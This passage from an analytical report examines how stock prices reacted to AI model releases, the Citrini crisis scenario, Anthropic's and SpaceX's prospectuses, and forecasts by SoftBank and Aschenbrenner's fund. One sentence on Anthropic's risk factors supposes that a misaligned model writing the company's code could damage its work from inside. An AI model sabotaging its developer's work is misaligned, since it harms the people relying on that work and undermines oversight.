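Averages over many releases say little about how investors interpret a model. Two Chinese releases, 18 months apart, show that a similar fall in the market can have quite different causes. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. On July 16, 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranked third on a broad index of model ability. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared how prices changed:

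| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1% |

Broad indexes fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but chip companies lost the most after R1, and other Chinese AI labs lost the most after K3. Taboga attributes the difference to what each release implied about costs. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported spending about $5.6 million on computing to train the underlying model and $294,000 on a later training stage, compared with an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. Most of the DeepSeek figures came from the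 company itself, and later analyses cast doubt on them.

If a leading model could cost so little, the industry would need fewer chips than analysts had forecast, and companies were planning to spend too much. Nvidia's shares fell because investors lowered their forecasts of demand for its chips. Shares in Meta and Amazon, which buy those chips in huge quantities, did not fall. Companies that use AI may even have gained. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US firms with high exposure to generative AI had abnormal returns 1.2 percentage points above those of firms with low exposure.

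Kimi K3 gave investors little reason to change their view of chip demand. Moonshot charged $15 for a million output tokens, and running a full set of standard tests on K3 cost only 29 percent less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its release meant that one more company could sell a model almost as good as the best for close to the usual price. That was worst for Zhipu and MiniMax, which sold similar models and had few other sources of income. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but earn most of their money elsewhere, fell by 0.7 and 1.3 percent.

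Investors reacted to K3 almost at once, but R1 had been public for a week when Nvidia's shares fell sharply on Monday, January 27. Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) reported that talk of the model's low cost and modest chips had grown over the weekend. DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart by that Monday, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, which Nusca's *DeepSeek* (2025) described as the largest one-day loss for any company in US history.

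R1 itself did not change between Friday and Monday, but an interpretation of it spread over the weekend, including a forecast that the world would need fewer chips. Of all the market reactions to new models, the reaction to R1 comes closest to showing that a forecast influenced investors. However, the download figures were also new, and investors could have worked out the implications for chips without reading anyone's analysis. Nobody has separated the effect of the commentary from the effect of the facts it discussed.

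The delay also shows how much an event study depends on its dates. US exchanges were closed on January 20, so the first trading day after R1's release was January 21. A window from one trading day before that date to one trading day after would miss the crash, while a window extending to the fifth trading day after would include it. Borri and colleagues list January 27 separately in their calendar as the date of "market recognition", but their event study uses the release date.

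The figures in the comparison are plain price changes with no expected return subtracted, and Taboga warns that none of them are estimates of causal effects. If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the S&P 500, its abnormal return would be about −14 percent in the first case and −1.6 percent in the second. Taboga also chose the windows based on when commentators said that prices had reacted, which makes a large movement more likely to appear. Both windows were in an earnings season, and the one in July 2026 coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed escalation in the US war with Iran. Other news could have added to the losses or reduced them, so the figures are not even upper limits on the models' effects.

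The forecast implied by the fall in Nvidia's share price was wrong, at least over the following year. The company's quarterly revenue nearly doubled within a year, from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, because cheaper models led people to use far more AI. If the crash made any company more cautious about buying chips, increased purchases by others more than offset it.

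## How markets react to published AI scenarios and reports

On Sunday, February 22, 2026, an investment research firm called Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis in 2028. On Monday, US share prices fell. No new model came out with the scenario, so this episode is a better test of a forecast's influence than the release of R1 or Kimi K3. But investors had several other reasons to sell that Monday, including news about AI capabilities.

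### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is written as a memo to investors dated June 2028. By then, AI agents have replaced many software engineers, financial advisors and middle managers. Companies spend the wages they save on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. Output keeps rising, but the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary consumers. Unemployment climbs to 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 falls by 38 percent, as Lichtenberg recounts in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Software companies owned by private equity funds default on their loans, and borrowers who once had good salaries default on their mortgages.

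Citrini also named companies in its scenario. AI agents that shop for people avoid Visa's and Mastercard's fees, and cheap rivals built with AI coding tools take business from DoorDash and Uber Eats. In the preface, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". Vlastelica and Ford, in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, also quote Citrini as being "certain some of these scenarios won't materialise".

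On Monday the S&P 500 closed 1.0 percent lower and a fund that tracks software companies lost 4.7 percent, according to the market news service Briefing.com in *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026). IBM fell 13.1 percent, its worst day since October 2000. Among the companies Citrini had named, American Express lost 7.2 percent and Capital One 8.8 percent. Vlastelica and Ford report that DoorDash and Blackstone fell at least 6 percent, and Uber, Visa and Mastercard at least 4 percent.

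Many headlines cited the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which fell by 822 points, or 1.7 percent. The Dow weights companies by share price rather than by size, so large falls in IBM and American Express, whose share prices are fairly high, made Monday look worse than it was for the market as a whole.

### Other reasons to sell

Software shares had been falling for weeks, as new features in Anthropic's Claude, including plugins for office work, led investors to doubt that companies would keep paying for specialist software. According to Lichtenberg's *People are getting fake news on their phones* (2026), the sector had lost about $2 trillion in value. On Friday, February 20, Anthropic released a security tool, and cybersecurity shares fell. They fell again on Monday, when a fund that tracks them lost 4.65 percent (Wallstreetcn, *Anthropic continues to shake the market*, 2026).

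Trade policy also changed over the weekend. The Supreme Court struck down many of President Donald Trump's tariffs on Friday. Trump announced a temporary 10 percent tariff to replace them and raised it to 15 percent on Saturday, according to CBA Newsroom's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026).

On Monday, Anthropic published *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), a blog post saying that Claude Code could automate much of the work of updating COBOL systems, which had required large teams of consultants. COBOL is a decades-old programming language that banks, insurers and governments still run on IBM mainframes. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) linked the fall in IBM's shares to the post. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, warned investors the same day to prepare for bankruptcies in the software industry.

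Private equity and private credit firms had a further problem, because the Financial Times had reported the week before that one of them, Blue Owl, was restricting withdrawals from its funds.

### What fell, and when

Before trading began, investors were mainly watching the tariffs. At 8:00 a.m. in New York, futures pointed to the S&P 500 opening 33 points lower, or about half a percent, according to Briefing.com's *Futures point to lower open* (2026). By 9:23, they pointed to a 20-point fall. The index then opened almost flat and briefly rose, which surprised Sosnick, the chief strategist at the broker Interactive Brokers (*Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, 2026).

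The flat opening makes it hard to blame the 15 percent tariff for the losses that followed, because investors had known about it since Saturday. Monday did bring some new trade news, including a report that the European Union had paused approval of its deal with the United States. The flat opening is also evidence against the Citrini memo as the cause, since FXStreet's *The Citrini report* (2026) describes the memo as already viral among traders before the sell-off. But a 7,000-word memo about a dozen industries takes longer to read and pass on than a new tariff rate, which investors can react to within minutes.

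By 10:05 the S&P 500 was down 0.6 percent. Five of its eleven sectors were still rising, but DoorDash had lost 7.4 percent and Blackstone 5 percent (Briefing.com, *Stocks pullback from Friday's advance*, 2026). By 11:35 the index had lost 64 of the 72 points it would lose that day, and the software fund was down 4.6 percent, close to its final loss (*Market swings lower as volatility ramps*, 2026).

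IBM's losses came later. Briefing.com did not mention IBM in its 11:35 or 1:10 updates, though both listed large falls in other technology shares. At 2:30 IBM was down 9.9 percent, according to *S&P 500 Leads Losses, IBM, Workday, Expedia Slide* (2026). It then lost another 3.6 percent of its value before the close, while the S&P 500 recovered slightly. Something specific to IBM was evidently pushing its shares down, and the COBOL post is the obvious candidate.

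Comparing companies helps separate the causes further. The table uses Vlastelica and Ford's list of companies that Citrini named, which may be incomplete.

| Company | Change on February 23 | Named by Citrini | Other reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Express | −7.2% | Yes | None specific to the company |
| Capital One | −8.8% | Yes | None specific to the company |
| DoorDash | −6% or worse | Yes | Investors reversing gains that followed its results |
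| KKR | −8.9% | Yes | Blue Owl's limits on withdrawals |
| IBM | −13.1% | Not listed | Anthropic's COBOL post |
| CrowdStrike | −9.9% | Not listed | Anthropic's security tool |
| Expedia | −7.4% | Not listed | Citigroup lowered its price target |
| Williams-Sonoma | −6.0% | Not listed | Tariffs on imported goods |

The card companies' losses are the best evidence that the memo moved prices. These companies don't import goods, and Anthropic had not released a product that competes with them. If American Express normally moved one and a half times as much as the market, the market's fall would explain only 1.5 points of its 7.2 percent loss. Briefing.com did not mention Citrini in its closing report, but it attributed the fall in card companies to fears that AI could reduce spending by high earners, as happens in the memo.

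The other groups are less informative. KKR and Blackstone were already falling because of Blue Owl. CrowdStrike had fallen on Friday, before the memo existed, and accounts differ on whether Citrini named it. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) implies that it did. The falls at Expedia and Williams-Sonoma show that a stock could drop 6 or 7 percent on such a bad day for reasons that had little to do with the memo.

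Nobody appears to have published a formal event study of the memo. The nearest substitute is *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026), which examines 31 companies around Anthropic's announcements. Eight of them sell maintenance or modernization of old computer systems, and 16 are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. Gong measured their abnormal returns against seven large software and cloud companies. From Monday, February 23 to Wednesday, February 25, the sellers lost 6.4 percent and the financial companies 2.6 percent relative to that benchmark. Almost all of the losses came on Monday; the figures for Tuesday and Wednesday alone were −0.9 and +0.3 percent.

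Gong attributes the losses to news of what Anthropic's tools could do. That makes sense for the sellers, but a bank that can update its old systems more cheaply should save money. Citrini's memo better explains why banks and card companies fell, and Gong's model has no variable for it. However, the same 16 financial companies lost a similar amount, 3.1 percent relative to the benchmark, around March 5, when the memo was no longer new and Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs.

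The sample has other weaknesses. Companies whose filings mentioned old systems more often did not fall significantly more than the others. The standard errors also treat the companies as independent, although all of them traded on the same Monday and were exposed to the same news. The benchmark companies also fell, with Microsoft down 3.2 percent, so Gong's figures probably understate how far the other companies fell.

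The memo probably took several percent off the share prices of the card companies and perhaps DoorDash, added to the losses in software and private equity, and had little to do with IBM's fall. Its direct effect on the whole market was small. The nine companies on Vlastelica and Ford's list made up roughly 3 percent of the S&P 500's value. If they fell by an average of 6 percent entirely because of the memo, that would account for about 0.2 points of the index's 1.0 percent fall. The memo could have caused more of the fall only if it also frightened investors into selling companies it did not name.

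### A cause or an excuse

Commentators disagreed about whether the memo had caused the fall. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist quoted by Vlastelica and Ford, said the market had fallen sharply over "a literal work of fiction" after barely reacting to real bad news. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) more cautiously described the dip as perhaps the first that self-published fiction had partly caused. Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compared the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners mistook for news.

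The Financial Times, quoted by Fortune (2026), wrote that an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall". Sosnick's account partly supports this. Almost two weeks earlier, he had noticed that investors had shifted from asking which businesses AI could improve to asking which it could ruin. By then they had sold shares in insurance brokers, wealth managers, real estate brokers and logistics companies in turn.

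These two views are compatible. The same memo might have had no effect a year earlier, when investors were more optimistic, but could still have had one in February 2026. If investors were already ready to sell, the COBOL post or Taleb's warning might have set off a similar fall within days without the memo. The memo would then mostly have affected when the fall happened and which shares fell. Without it, card companies might have escaped, since neither Anthropic nor Taleb had given investors a reason to sell their shares.

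Press reports can't show whether the memo caused the fall, because they partly repeat one another and may not add new evidence. Sosnick, for example, wrote that the memo was "said to be" the immediate cause, but added that he had not been able to read it and was relying on news articles.

An investor who thought the memo was nonsense but expected others to sell Visa still had a reason to sell first, like the "trackers" in the earlier model. Many economists did think it was nonsense. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent from a year earlier. Flight also argued that replacing office workers would take so much computing power that its price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that if AI produced far more goods, prices would have to fall until people could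 afford them.

On Tuesday the S&P 500 regained roughly three-quarters of Monday's loss. It went from a loss of 0.1 percent for the year to a gain of 0.7 percent, according to Briefing.com's *After Hours Report*. The rebound would fit with investors having overreacted to a story, but shares often bounce after a bad day, and Tuesday also brought good news. Consumer confidence beat expectations, and Anthropic announced that its Claude Cowork plugins would work with existing office software. *Futures point to higher open* (2026) attributes the rebound in software shares to Anthropic's announcement and bargain hunting.

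The rebound was also uneven. On Tuesday and Wednesday, the financial companies regained only 0.3 of the 2.9 points they had lost relative to large software companies, according to Gong's figures. A brief market-wide scare would not explain this, though a strong recovery in the software companies might.

### Other essays and reports

*AI 2027* came out on April 3, 2025, the day after Trump announced sweeping tariffs on almost every country. The S&P 500 fell almost 5 percent on the day of publication and about 6 percent the next. If the daily noise in a share's abnormal return rose to 5 percentage points that week, *AI 2027* would have had to move the share's price by about 10 percent for the effect to be detectable. Choosing which shares to test would also be hard, because the scenario's leading company is fictional.

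Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in early June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible and expected companies to build computing clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The essay may have contributed to a rise of about 5 percent in Nvidia's shares on June 5, but Nvidia had also just announced its next generation of chips and was days away from splitting its shares, which often attracts small investors. The essay was also about as long as a book, so its readers would have reacted over weeks rather than on one day.

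In an essay published in February 2026, about two weeks before Citrini's memo, the AI executive Matt Shumer compared office workers to the public in February 2020, just before Covid-19 spread across the United States. Sosnick thought the essay had moved the market. But investors were selling one industry after another during those weeks in response to new AI tools, so the essay's effect is hard to isolate, as it is for Citrini's memo. It is harder still because Shumer's essay didn't include a list of named companies.

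In August 2025, a report from MIT's NANDA project found that about 95 percent of the organizations it studied were getting no measurable return from generative AI. On August 19, after the press covered the report, Nvidia's shares fell by about 3.5 percent and those of Palantir, which sells AI and data software, fell by about 9 percent. Other events may have contributed to the falls, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few days earlier that investors were overexcited about AI, and traders were waiting for a speech by the head of the Federal Reserve. Any reaction to the report would also have been partly a response to its new interview and survey evidence, rather than to a forecast.

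### A better test

These cases have a selection problem as well as confounders. Citrini's memo became famous because prices fell the next day, while hundreds of other essays about AI drew no market reaction. Researchers should choose publications by a rule that doesn't depend on prices, such as including every long AI scenario or report from a fixed list of authors and organizations.

A study would need many publications to reliably detect a small market reaction. Suppose the abnormal return on a group of exposed shares has a daily standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the abnormal return after a single publication would have to be about 2.9 percent (1.96 × 1.5) to count as a detection. With 20 publications on separate days, the average would have to be only about 0.66 percent, because the noise shrinks by the square root of 20. However, the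 study would miss a true effect of that size half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detection, the true effect would need to be about 4.2 percent for one publication, or 0.94 percent on average for 20.

Shorter windows would also help. If price noise grows with the square root of time, half an hour of a six-and-a-half-hour trading day has noise of about 0.42 points, and one publication would need to move prices by only about 0.8 percent to be detectable. But that works only for texts that come out during trading hours and are absorbed quickly by investors. For a text published on a Sunday, as Citrini's was, researchers could compare prices minute by minute with the number of people sharing it. They would have to check whether the sharing came before the price moves, because people also share a memo to explain a fall that has already begun.

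The choice of shares matters just as much, so independent readers should score how much each company would gain or lose if the text were right before they look at prices. This prevents researchers from finding a link afterward for whichever companies happened to fall. It also lets them combine gloomy and optimistic texts by checking whether prices moved in the direction the scores implied. They could then compare each named company with a similar one that the text left out, which would remove the effect of tariffs or a general fear of AI. The comparison would understate the text's influence if investors applied its argument to the whole industry, as they may have done when JPMorgan and other financial shares fell alongside Capital One.

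Finally, researchers should leave out days with capability news, though that rule would exclude the Citrini memo and might exclude most others in 2026. Anthropic alone made announcements on three consecutive trading days, February 20 to 24, that the press linked to share prices. A more practical rule would drop only the companies affected by an announcement. For February 23, it would remove IBM, cybersecurity companies and perhaps all software companies, but keep the card and delivery companies. Researchers could also use only the hours before an announcement, but they would need its exact time, and Anthropic's COBOL post gives only a date.

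### From share prices to spending

Even a well-designed study would measure only changes in share prices. Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei estimated that a 10 percent fall in share prices lasting through the second quarter of 2026 would reduce US economic growth by about half a percentage point, partly by lowering business investment. If the effect is proportional, a 1 percent fall lasting as long would reduce growth by about 0.05 percentage points, but most of the fall on February 23 lasted only a day.

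DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang replied to Citrini on X that AI agents would transform the industry and that it would "need to adapt". His public response puts the memo on the second rung of the ladder, but it does not show that DoorDash changed its plans. A real effect is more likely to appear in lending to software companies, because the memo predicted that some of them would default. Researchers could compare interest rates and conditions on new software loans just before and just after February 22, although Blue Owl's troubles would complicate that comparison too.

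The reaction also provides little support for the idea that bold AI forecasts attract money to the buildout. In Citrini's story, AI improves very quickly and companies keep buying more computing power, so investors who took it seriously had a reason to buy chipmakers even as they sold card companies. But semiconductor shares were down at midday, according to Sosnick, and Briefing.com reported no material gains at the close among companies supplying the buildout.

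## AI forecasts in prospectuses and investor materials

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells stock to the public for the first time and can spend the money it raises on chips, whereas ordinary trading of its shares brings it no money. If AI forecasts help finance the buildout, the documents companies write to sell new shares are an obvious place to look for them.

### Anthropic's claims about the future

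Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the prospectus on October 26 as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On November 18 it priced the shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78. In *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down*, Ingram (2026) called the IPO the largest in history.

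In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", the company's phrase for AI systems that build and train their own successors. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic argues that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026) reported that Anthropic said in an amendment filed on November 2 that AI might soon speed up its research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy, though it had not found that any current model had done so.

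Anthropic and its staff made other forecasts in the same months, outside the prospectus. The table shows what each claim rests on.

| Claim | Where it appeared | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than a 60% chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Co-founder Jack Clark, May | Clark's own forecast |
| The length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every four months | Company essay, June | METR's measurements |
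| AI will change the economy more than electricity or the internet did | Draft prospectus, September | Anthropic's judgment |
| Anthropic must close the loop or lose to rivals | Prospectus, October | Anthropic's judgment |
| Claude writes a growing share of the company's code and does more of its research | Prospectus, October | Anthropic's experience |
| AI may soon speed up research past the policy threshold | Amendment, November | Internal estimates and expectations for future models |

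METR is the only outside source among these, and Clark gives the only date, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both appeared before the public filing, in places where Anthropic was not formally offering shares.

The METR trend appeared in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay published three days after the confidential draft. Under the heading "Evidence from the outside world", it listed three versions of Claude, which could finish tasks of four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. METR did the measuring, but Anthropic built these models and used the curve to argue that progress would continue. This resembles the loop that critics describe, but it lacks the most important step, an investor who paid more because of the curve. The essay was also unusual as sales material, since Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause in AI development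 just as it prepared to sell shares, as Fortune (2026) noted.

On November 5, during the offering, METR published an outside assessment of Anthropic that supported the claim about faster research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the assessment. METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speedup. The shares went on sale two weeks later, above the proposed price range.

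That sequence is weak evidence of influence, because METR had reported new findings as well as a view of the future, and buyers had also just seen Anthropic's third-quarter results. Prediction markets on Anthropic's value could help separate the effect of METR's report from that of the results. Mowshowitz reports that these markets implied a fall of about 4 percent when news of the third-quarter revenue came out, and they could also show whether there was a comparable move on November 5.

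### What the accounts could justify on their own

An investor could have bought Anthropic's shares on its financial results, without any view on self-improving AI. Revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). More than 11,900 customers were spending over $100,000, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure costs fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 48 percent in the first half of 2026. In the second quarter, Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, a margin of 8 percent.

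Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the half year. Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes The Register's explanation that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting adjustment tied to the company's soaring valuation. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into its shares, so it had to report a bigger loss when investors expected more of the company.

Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, when revenue reached $17 billion.

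Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy*, argued that the offering makes sense only to someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. He also dismissed the idea that the company was profitable, four weeks before the public filing reported the second-quarter profit. The size of Anthropic's commitments is a stronger argument for his view. Huxiu puts them at more than $530 billion for computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years, while Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put them at about $800 billion.

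Those sums depend less on superintelligence than they appear to. Spread evenly, they come to between $53 billion and $100 billion a year. To keep computing costs at or below 48 percent of revenue, their share in early 2026, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of between $110 billion and $208 billion. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so sales would have to grow by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.1. Even at the third quarter's slower growth rate, that would take between four and nine months. Sales may well grow more slowly than that, and customers presumably buy more partly because the models keep improving. But a forecast that customers will spend three times as much would be enough to pay for the computing, and it is much more modest than a forecast that the models will build their successors.

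In November 2025 Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, more than six times its revenue for that year. A company that signs such a contract must be relying on some forecast of its own growth. Anthropic might have based that forecast on METR's curve, Clark's views about automated research or a sales chart, and readers of the published accounts cannot tell which.

Professional investors could debate the merits of AI companies on financial grounds, without discussing AGI. In June the data firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic on measures such as capital efficiency, which compares a company's revenue with the money it has raised. Anthropic scored 0.37 and OpenAI 0.16. PitchBook also warned that Amazon and Google were Anthropic's largest shareholders as well as its largest sources of revenue, so if either one pulled back, Anthropic's funding and revenue would both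 suffer.

### How the law shapes a prospectus

A prospectus is imperfect evidence of what managers believe, because they write it to persuade investors and their lawyers write it to avoid lawsuits. The US Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 largely protects a listed company from private lawsuits over a wrong forecast if the company labels it as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings. This protection does not cover statements made in connection with an IPO, and buyers can sue over a materially false statement in a registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them.

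A company may still publish forecasts in a prospectus, and courts do not treat an honest opinion as false just because it turns out wrong. But lawyers for disappointed shareholders could quote a specific date for self-improving AI. Managers who privately plan around 2028 therefore have good reason to leave the year out, so its absence is weak evidence about their plans. If executives start giving dates on Anthropic's first earnings calls as a public company, where the legal protection for forecasts applies, then legal caution probably kept the dates out before.

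Courts are more forgiving when a company has warned investors about what could go wrong. Risk factors fill about 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company told investors that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models "write a large and growing share of our code", so a misaligned model could damage its work from inside.

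Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* included a mock version of how securities lawyers might handle this subject, in which the company could not guarantee that its products would not end civilization. The filing's actual wording is similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but the phrase "could pose" does not commit the company to any number. Mowshowitz thought the filing played the danger down so that Anthropic would sound like a normal company. Either way, the risk factors are poor evidence that a forecast of catastrophe influenced any decision, because a careful lawyer would include them even if every manager thought the danger remote.

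### SpaceX

SpaceX went public in June 2026, four months after it bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. When Musk announced the purchase, he estimated that orbit would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. His forecast concerned the cost of computing rather than AI's capabilities. In April, Reuters reported that SpaceX's draft prospectus included a warning to investors that orbital data centers relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. A researcher who read only Musk's estimate or only the warning would misjudge how confident the company was in the project.

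For the financing of AI, a contract in the SpaceX prospectus probably matters more than Musk's forecast. *Anthropic's S-1*, a page from the share-trading platform Augment, notes that a competitor's filing revealed Anthropic's largest known contract. That competitor was SpaceX, which rents computing power to Anthropic and has an AI division that sells a rival model. SpaceX's investors were therefore relying partly on Anthropic's growth, which Anthropic's investors were also counting on to pay the rent. If Anthropic has overestimated demand, both companies will miss their targets, so similar optimism in the two prospectuses would not amount to two independent opinions.

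### SoftBank and superintelligence

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has for years told shareholders and lenders when he expects superintelligence. In 2017 he told a telecom conference that he expected it within 30 years and was hurrying to raise money for that reason. At SoftBank's annual meeting in June 2024 he predicted AI 10,000 times smarter than people within ten years and said the company existed to bring it about. That October he put the cost at $9 trillion, for 200 million chips and 400 gigawatts of power. He called this reasonable, arguing that superintelligence that replaced 5 percent of the world's economic output would bring in about $9 trillion every year.

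SoftBank then put $500 million into OpenAI in the autumn of 2024, agreed in 2025 to invest up to $30 billion more, and promised another $30 billion in February 2026. Its total commitment came to about $65 billion, for a stake of about 13 percent. To help pay for this, it sold its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion and arranged a $40 billion bridge loan.

Son made his forecast before the first OpenAI investment, so it could have influenced that decision. But between his June speech and the October investment, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and Son praised it enthusiastically. The timing is equally consistent with Son acting on a long-held prediction or being impressed by a new product.

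His earlier record suggests that the forecast, which was broad enough to justify almost any technology investment, did little to determine what SoftBank bought. After the 2017 speech he raised nearly $100 billion for the Vision Fund, which invested heavily in ride-hailing companies and in the office-rental company WeWork, which later went bankrupt. The fund also owned almost 5 percent of Nvidia but sold all of it in early 2019, before the AI boom multiplied the share price many times over. An investor following a forecast of superintelligence would probably not have sold the leading maker of AI chips while keeping a stake in an office-rental company.

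It is also hard to say what publishing the forecast changed. Son controls SoftBank's strategy and would have believed the same thing without publishing it. Publication could only have influenced other people, such as shareholders who might have objected or banks that might have refused to lend. The banks behind the $40 billion loan did not need to believe in superintelligence, because SoftBank could repay them by selling other holdings, including its shares in the chip designer Arm.

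### Charts in investor research, and word counts

Venture capital firms fairly often cite outside forecasters and data in their research, but mostly for measurements of what has already happened. BOND used figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train models, in a 340-page report on AI trends in May 2025. Air Street Capital included METR's task lengths in its *State of AI Report* that October. Sequoia went further than most in its essay for founders, where it extended METR's curve to make dated predictions out to 2037.

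Sequoia's essay also shows why citing a forecast is weak evidence of having relied on it. The essay appeared in January 2026, and within days the press reported that the firm was about to invest in Anthropic. Such deals usually take weeks to negotiate, so talks had probably begun before then. Sequoia may have used METR's curve in deciding to invest, or it may have decided first and then cited the curve to explain its enthusiasm to founders. An internal investment memo from late 2025 would show which, but venture firms rarely publish those.

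The data firm FactSet searched transcripts of earnings calls by S&P 500 companies and found that 306 of them used the term "AI" between mid-September and early December 2025, the most in at least ten years. This count is nearly useless for measuring the influence of forecasts, because a bank that mentions its new chatbot counts the same as a chipmaker that plans around AGI in 2028.

Narrower search terms also produce false matches. "AGI" is the stock ticker of the mining company Alamos Gold, and in tax documents it stands for adjusted gross income. Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs in summer 2025, so a count of the word "superintelligence" would have risen then even if nobody's expectations about AI had changed.

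A useful count would need people to read each passage and record whether it contained a prediction, whether the prediction had a date, whether it came from inside the company or from a named outsider, and whether the speaker connected it to a particular decision. At least two readers should classify a sample independently to show how often they disagree. Even then, the count would show only how often companies cite forecasts.

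### Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is the clearest case of a forecast turned into an investment policy. He announced the fund in June 2024, at about the same time as his essay *Situational Awareness*, and named it after the essay. Its first investors included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the summer of 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, and many clients had agreed to leave their money in it for years. It gained 47 percent after fees in the first half of that year.

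The fund's holdings closely match the essay. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the largest training cluster would need about 10 gigawatts of power by 2028 and 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production, by 2030. He also predicted that power would become the main constraint. At the end of 2025 the fund's largest disclosed positions included Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that can power data centers, and the AI cloud company CoreWeave. It also owned shares in bitcoin miners such as Core Scientific, whose sites already had the large grid connections that data centers need. The choice of miners and fuel cells is good evidence that Aschenbrenner used this forecast to decide what to buy, because someone who merely thought AI was promising would more likely have bought Nvidia and Microsoft.

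The size of the fund is less certain than the published figures suggest. They come from the 13F, a quarterly form on which large American investment managers list their US-traded shares and some options. The fund's reported total rose from about $250 million at the end of 2024 to about $5.5 billion a year later. But managers must list an option at the value of the shares it covers, not at what it cost. A fund that pays $10 million for the right to buy $100 million of Intel shares reports $100 million, and Aschenbrenner's fund held a large position of this kind in Intel. The form includes put options, which gain value when a share falls, but omits short sales, which are bets on a fall made by selling borrowed shares. It also omits most foreign shares, cash, and stakes in private companies, such as the one the fund reportedly held in Anthropic. Managers can file the form up to 45 days after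 the quarter ends, by which time they may have sold everything on it.

It is less clear that publishing the forecast changed where money went. Aschenbrenner would presumably have bought the same shares if he had kept his views private. The first investors had committed by the time the essay came out, so the published version cannot have persuaded them, though they may have read drafts or heard the argument from him. The essay is more likely to have influenced later clients. It made him famous when he was an analyst in his early twenties with no record as a fund manager, and he probably could not have raised so much without it. Some of those clients would otherwise have put the money into another AI fund, and by 2025 the 47 percent return was itself a reason to invest.

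Little of this money went directly to building data centers, because a company receives no cash when investors buy its shares on an exchange. The fund may have helped CoreWeave and Bloom Energy a little by raising their share prices, but many other investors were also buying the shares.

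## Why companies say they spend on data centers and chips

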